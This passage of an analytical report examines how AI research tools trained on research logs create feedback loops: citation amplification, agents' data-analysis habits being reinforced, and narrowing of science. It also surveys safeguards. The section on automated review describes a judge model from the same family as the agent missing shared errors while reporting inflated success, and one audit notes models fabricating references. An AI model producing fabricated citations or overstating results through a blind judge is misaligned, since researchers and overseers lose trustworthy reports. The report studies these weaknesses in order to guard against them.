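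Agents can also produce records of their own work. *Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs and tests models for outlining organs and lesions in medical images. The system was run twice on 31 datasets, and it beat the best of 14 existing designs on 22 datasets in one run and 18 in the other. The researchers released the records of both runs, which cover 1,343 model designs, including the failures. The records contain real outcomes, but they have selection bias because the system spent more of its budget on ideas that had started well. The reported results are for the system that made the records, not for a model trained on them.

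The strongest evidence that training on research records can work comes from Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*. They had agents turn 1,000 AI papers into Scientist World, a set of tasks that each have working code and a score for how much a new method improves on the paper's. They also released 6,400 hours of records from AI agents attempting these tasks, with an average of 25 experiments per attempt.

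Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to propose ideas, first on 1,000 examples from the records and then on 1,500 ideas with measured results. In the second stage, each idea's credit depended on how it compared with other ideas for the same task. They tested the model by having GPT-5.6 Sol carry out its ideas on ten papers held out from training. A score of 0 matches the paper's own method, and 100 is the average size of the gain or loss in a reference group of leading models. The median score was 41 before training, 84 after the first stage and 106 after the second.

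This design deals with two of the earlier objections. Each task has outcomes for several ideas, not just for the one somebody preferred, and in the final test the same model carried out all the ideas. The results are still noisy, and ten papers is a small sample. The tasks also came with a fixed question and a score to improve, so the model didn't have to judge which questions were worth asking.

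| Record | Whose decisions? | What the record shows about outcomes | Reported gain from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResearchTrails | Human researchers', as reconstructed by a model | Whether a choice stayed in the code | Similarity to the human's next step rose from 1.03 to 1.51 out of 4 |
| IdeaTrail | A model's, working towards a known ending | No experimental results | None established |
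| Camyla | AI agents' | Measured accuracy | None reported |
| Scientist World | AI agents' | Measured improvement on a published method | Median score rose from 41 to 106 |

So far, the records with good measures of whether a decision was right come from AI agents rather than people. Anthropic's sessions include human decisions and some evidence of how they turned out, but the only information about the alternatives is a model's opinion.

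### From one laboratory to another

A laboratory's choices depend on its equipment, budget and staff. Air Street Press gives the example of a laboratory that never used cryo-electron microscopy, an expensive imaging technique, because it didn't own the microscope it requires. A model trained on the laboratory's records would learn that the technique is rarely the right choice. If the records included the cost of each option and the reason for rejecting it, the model could at least distinguish a bad idea from an unaffordable one.

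ResearchTrails provides some evidence that lessons can transfer between projects. Besides training a model, Gong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 study 19 projects and write a guide to predicting the next decision. With this guide, another model averaged 1.62 out of 4 on 134 other projects, compared with 1.33 without it. The model also averaged 1.33 with a guide based only on the 19 projects' finished papers, and 1.35 with a guide based on the projects' decisions in shuffled order. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the order of the steps.

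But much of the guide describes the usual sequence of work. According to the guide, for example, a researcher who has data but no way to score results will define one. Most machine-learning projects need the same parts, so it's not surprising that this advice carries over. It would help less in choosing between two promising ideas. All the projects also came from one AI conference, and Scientist World uses only AI papers, so neither tests whether the lessons would hold in other settings, such as a biology laboratory.

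Air Street Press proposes a stricter test. Some models would learn from papers alone and others from papers plus decision histories. Both groups and human experts would then rank possible next experiments in unfamiliar laboratories and fields before anyone knew the results. Scores would depend on how much information each choice yielded per dollar and per week, how accurate the forecasts were, and how quickly weak ideas were dropped. If the histories helped only in the laboratory that produced them, they would still be useful there as memory.

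The comparison between Gong and colleagues' two guides is a small version of this test, and the guide based on histories did better. A complete test would require running the experiments that the models recommend, including those that the original researchers chose not to run.

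## Feedback loops between research tools and the researchers who use them

A literature finder influences what researchers read, and a coding agent influences how they analyse their data. If the next version of either tool trains on what those researchers did, it will learn partly from the effects of earlier versions.

### How a citation comes back as a higher rank

Suppose a literature finder ranks papers partly by citation count. It shows a paper near the top of a list, a researcher reads and cites it, and the new citation moves the paper up in later searches.

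The best evidence that showing researchers a paper leads them to cite it comes from an email listing new economics papers, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sends to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues) studied a period when a paper's place in the list depended on when staff finished processing it, which was effectively random. The paper at the top got 33% more views, 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The average paper had 13.6 citations, so first place added three or four. *Last but not Least* (2010) found that position in the daily lists of the preprint server arXiv made up to a twofold difference to how much papers were read and cited. But authors could influence their place there by timing their submissions, so the effect of position is harder to isolate than in the NBER study.

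Some tools are designed to feed researchers' citations back into what they recommend. Ai2's March 2025 introduction to PaperFinder describes a ranking formula that combines relevance with other criteria and favours recent and highly cited papers. Citations also help a paper become a candidate for ranking, because PaperFinder follows references from the passages it finds and adds papers that many of them cite. Citations have a weaker effect in another literature finder, whose maker, Keenious, says they only reorder papers of similar relevance.

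How much the loop amplifies an early advantage depends on its gain g, the number of further citations that each extra citation brings through better ranking. If a lucky week at the top of a list brings ten extra citations, the eventual total is

10 · (1 + g + g² + …) = 10 / (1 − g).

That is about 14 if g is 0.3 and 50 if g is 0.8. If g is 1 or more, there is no limit. A preference for recent papers works against the loop, because a paper gets older while its citations accumulate.

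Feedback loops can form much faster through clicks than through citations. *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar* (Feldman, 2020) describes training a ranker for Ai2's academic search engine on about three years of logs. Three of the ranker's 22 inputs were based on citation counts. Feldman first removed searches where the clicks seemed to make no sense, keeping a search only if all the clicked papers beat every unclicked one on at least one of five measures: citations, recency, and how well the title, the authors and the venue each matched the query.

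This filter removed about a third of the data and improved the final results by 10% to 15%, so most of what it removed was probably noise. But it also removed searches where someone passed over famous papers for an older, obscure one with better content. Training on those searches could have made the ranker rely less on citations.

### Which papers Asta cites

Ai2 has published counts of the papers that Asta cites in its reports. *Making AI citations count with Asta* (Atmakuri, Singh and Downey, 2025) introduced the data, which at the time covered 113,292 queries over more than seven months. Asta's reports made 4,951,364 citations to 2,072,623 papers, or about 44 per query and 2.4 per paper. The most cited paper, which introduced the language model GPT-3, had 919 citations. The top five were all well-known papers on language processing, but together they received only 0.06% of the citations.

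Atmakuri and colleagues compared Asta's citations with those in papers published in the same months of 2025. They sampled the papers' citations down to Asta's total, kept only the works that both sources had cited, and ranked these works separately for each source.

| Each source's most cited papers | Share of Asta's citations | Share of authors' citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 36.8% | 49.7% |
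| Top 1% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| Top 0.5% | 7.1% | 18.3% |

Asta therefore spread its citations more evenly than human authors did, but the size of the gap depends on the method. In the first version of the analysis, which did not downsample the authors' citations, the top 1% received 9.2% of Asta's citations and 30.6% of the authors'. Ai2 corrected this in November 2026. The corrected comparison covers only papers whose full text Asta can search. Without that restriction, the figures are 11.7% for Asta and 18.7% for authors.

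Atmakuri and colleagues report no evidence that Asta favours already popular papers more than authors do. The table only weakly supports this, because it ranks papers by their citations within those months, not by how famous they were beforehand. A tool could spread its citations evenly over 10,000 papers that were all famous already. The figures also cover a single period, whereas a feedback loop would appear as a change over time. Databases don't count citations in Asta's reports, so those citations affect later rankings only if a researcher then cites the same papers.

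Other evidence on whether AI directs attention to famous papers is mixed. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited references produced by ten models. Excluding fabricated references, the median paper cited by each of two GPT-5 models had more than 1,000 citations. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) also found that models favoured older and highly cited work and produced fewer citations that contrast with earlier findings.

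*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite among people. After Microsoft added an AI chat to its search engine Bing in February 2023, readers who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to readers who came from Google. They also opened slightly newer papers with fewer citations. Authors whose abstracts began to show signs of AI writing shifted their citations in the same direction, towards papers 0.38 years newer on average. The study couldn't establish that AI caused either change, and its data end in June 2024.

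These results may differ because of how the models find papers. A model that writes references from memory will tend to produce papers that appeared often in its training data, while a search tool can find rarely mentioned ones. But search doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose up to 10 papers to cite from a random panel of 30, so neither memory nor search determined which papers were available. Every model concentrated its citations on certain papers far more than expected by chance, while experts given the same panels did not.

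The same study then ran the process as a loop, adding papers written by models to the pool after each round. The share of citations going to real papers fell from 100% to 15.6% because the added papers made real ones rare in the panels. If real papers made up a twentieth of a panel, for example, choosing at random would give them only 5% of the citations. Models cited each real paper more often when it did appear, so the decline did not come from a growing preference for generated papers. The experiment included no human researchers, who might have ignored most of the generated papers.

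### When the assistant writes most of the work

The loop for coding and analysis agents is shorter. The agent writes code, a researcher accepts it, and the accepted code becomes a training example for the next model.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic doesn't say that it trains new models on this code, but Cursor trains its coding agent on users' reactions to the agent's edits.

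When researchers write their own analysis, the code records what they chose. When they accept an agent's analysis, it records only that they found the agent's choice good enough. Take a dataset with missing values, where a researcher can either delete the incomplete rows or fill in estimates. Suppose both are defensible, and researchers left to themselves would delete the rows half the time. The agent deletes them in 90% of analyses. Researchers make their own decision in a share h of sessions and otherwise accept what the agent did. The share of deletions in the log, which the next model learns to reproduce, is then

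m_next = (1 − h) · m + h · u,

where m is the agent's current share of deletions (0.9) and u is the researchers' own (0.5).

After five rounds of training, the agent's share falls to 63% if researchers decide for themselves in 20% of sessions, but is still 86% if they do so in only 2%. In the second case, the log would show almost universal acceptance, which an operator could easily mistake for agreement. Researchers may also pick up the agent's habit, in which case u rises towards 0.9 and their decisions no longer correct anything.

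A model can also take over the checking. Anthropic uses a Claude judge to score its staff's sessions and an automated Claude reviewer to read every proposed code change. A judge from the same model family as the agent may have learned from much the same data and so miss the same mistakes.

Suppose 20% of an agent's analyses are wrong and the judge detects half of these errors, so it reports a success rate of 90%. Training on its verdicts could eventually remove all the errors it detects, which would raise the true success rate from 80% to 90%. The judge would then report 100%, and its verdicts could not improve the agent further. A judge from another model family that detected half of the remaining errors would report 95%.

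Anthropic's evidence only partly addresses this problem. The judge showed no general preference for models' suggestions in the next-step test, but that test can't reveal mistakes that both the judge and the model making the suggestions miss. Anthropic also found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic describes these as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the result is little evidence of how well Claude catches its own.

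Using a different model as the judge helps, but it can introduce other biases. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) had two models score 73,489 health and life science articles. GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells than to work on surveys, patients and students. Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine learning than GPT-OSS-120B did. Because the two sets of scores differed systematically by topic, at least one model was biased. If either model's scores were used to reward research ideas, the ideas would drift towards the topics that model scored highly.

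### Is research getting narrower?

If these loops were strong, research might converge on fewer topics. The largest study of this question is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). They used a language model to find papers that applied AI among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how wide an area equal-sized batches of papers covered.

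The papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller area than the others, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people work on the same popular result without building on one another's work. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, so they had good reason to keep using it.

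Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data best explained where scientists used AI. AI is easiest to apply to questions that already have large datasets, and those questions aren't spread evenly over a field. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found a similar pattern. In most fields, the share of work on the five most common topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI.

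Both studies compare papers that use AI with papers that don't, so they can't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Only 0.75% of the papers in the first study used AI. A narrow group of papers makes the whole literature narrower only if it replaces broader work. Some of the difference may come from shared methods, since abstracts that all mention neural networks will look more alike even if the papers study different questions.

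Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked at the whole literature instead, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. They measured diversity by how little the scientific terms in randomly paired papers overlapped. Diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but the decline began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

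In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed to fall sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the fall disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases that journals had been standardising, such as those on licences and authors' contributions. But the measure might miss a narrowing within a specialty, because two randomly chosen papers already have almost nothing in common.

A finer measure does show papers becoming more similar to recent work. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared passages from about 26,000 papers in eight fields with passages from the preceding five years. It always searched the same number of earlier papers, so the growth of the literature couldn't produce more matches. The share of text that closely resembled recent work rose from an average of 0.43% between 2015 and 2020 to 1.34% in 2025. Pairs of passages that made essentially the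 same scientific point became about five times as common. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the study doesn't establish its cause.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that using language models at first broadened medical research and later narrowed it. It also found that this use raised the share of papers reporting only statistically significant results, in both medicine and social science. If so, tools that learn from published papers will have even fewer failed ideas to learn from.

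Even a clear narrowing would not show that retraining on logs had caused it. Most of the AI in the study by Hao and colleagues was conventional machine learning, which doesn't learn from researchers' reactions. A model that never changes can also make people's work more alike if they all ask it for advice. In the citation experiment, models concentrated on certain papers in a single round, before any loop had started. The trends' early start doesn't settle whether retraining contributed, because academic search engines were already learning from clicks before ChatGPT.

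An operator could test whether the feedback loop narrows researchers' work by retraining a second copy of the tool on the outcomes of randomly chosen suggestions, the control used in Krauth and colleagues' simulations. If work narrowed with each round of retraining only among researchers using the ordinary copy, the likely cause would be retraining on the outcomes of the tool's own suggestions.

### Safeguards

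Operators of research tools have tried several ways to weaken these loops or make them easier to detect. Other safeguards come from work on recommenders or language models.

| Safeguard | What it adds | Evidence from research tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomising a small share of suggestions | Outcomes for options the tool wouldn't have chosen | Tested on search results; carried over for agents |
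| Logging propensities and candidate lists | A way to tell rejected options from unseen ones | Propensities tested in search; candidate lists carried over |
| A comparison group without the tool | What researchers would have done anyway | Observational comparisons, and randomised tests of features |
| Marks on model-written text | A way to separate human choices from the model's | Used to count code; benefit for training carried over |
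| A frozen or independent judge | A standard that doesn't change with the model | Tested in search |
| Late outcomes | Evidence that doesn't depend on the user's reaction | Retractions checked; replication not yet a training signal |

Randomising lowers the success rate only slightly on average. If an assistant shows an alternative in 5% of sessions, and the alternative succeeds 6 percentage points less often, the overall success rate falls by 0.3 points. Over 10,000 sessions, the alternative gets 500 trials, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points. Over 1,000 sessions, the standard error is about 7 points, which is too large for a 6-point difference to be detected reliably. A research tool with few users can therefore test only a few alternatives at a time.

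Some individual losses are also much larger than the average. An irrelevant paper in fifth place wastes a few seconds, but a bad analysis plan could waste a week, so an agent should randomise only among acceptable plans. Semantic Scholar used a lower-risk form of randomisation, swapping search results to correct its click data for position bias. NBER has randomised the order of papers in its emails since September 2015. Some arXiv users have suggested showing each reader a different order, which would spread the advantage of first place over many papers.

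Candidate lists matter because users never see most of the options. Semantic Scholar's ranker had to order 1,000 papers per search, but its logs covered only the 10 to 30 on the pages people saw. Feldman's first model did well on held-back logs, but its errors in use were so bizarre that it was unusable. Storing all 1,000 candidates would have let the team distinguish papers that users ignored from papers they never saw, and choose some of the unseen ones for random trials. It would also have taken far more space, and it still wouldn't have revealed which candidates users wanted.

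A comparison group is harder to arrange, because many researchers won't give up a useful tool, so operators more often compare two versions of it. *From Who You Know to What You Read* (2022) describes a randomised test of adding messages to a live paper recommender about why a paper might be relevant. It reports no significant difference between one type of message and the control group in how far clicks favoured prominent authors.

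Comparing individuals can't fully measure narrowing, because it is a property of a group. People without the tool also read papers by those who have it, so their work may narrow too. An operator would do better to randomise whole laboratories or fields, although this leaves far fewer units to compare.

Model-written text has to be marked when the model generates it. Kusumegi and colleagues had to infer AI use from the wording of abstracts, and they acknowledge that this misses text that people have edited heavily. The signs also change quickly. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the word "delve", a well-known sign of ChatGPT's style, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Anthropic uses an attribution system to count the code Claude writes, but even that system has gaps. With reliable marks, a company could give more weight to lines that people wrote or changed. The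 case for doing so comes mainly from research on model collapse, where keeping the original human data limits the damage.

Semantic Scholar built an independent test of its search engine from 250 real queries. Two people spent two or three days breaking the queries into parts, such as author, year and topic, so that a program could check whether the top results matched. The share of queries that passed rose from about 70% to 93% during development, and Feldman found that this test reflected users' opinions of the search engine better than the score based on clicks did. But to pass, the results also had to be in order of either citations or recency, so a ranker that learned to ignore citation counts could fail even if its results were useful. The team also used the same 250 queries to improve the ranker, which made the test less independent over time.

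Ai2 has checked one late outcome, retractions, by comparing Asta's citations with a database of retracted papers. It found 5,448 citations to retracted papers, or 0.11% of the total, and is working on flagging or removing such papers. Replication is slow, but it would be a stronger test of the work that an assistant helped to produce.

Later citations are a convenient substitute because they are plentiful and easy to count, but they depend on which papers people saw, as the NBER emails showed. A tool trained on them would therefore be rewarded partly for its own past recommendations.
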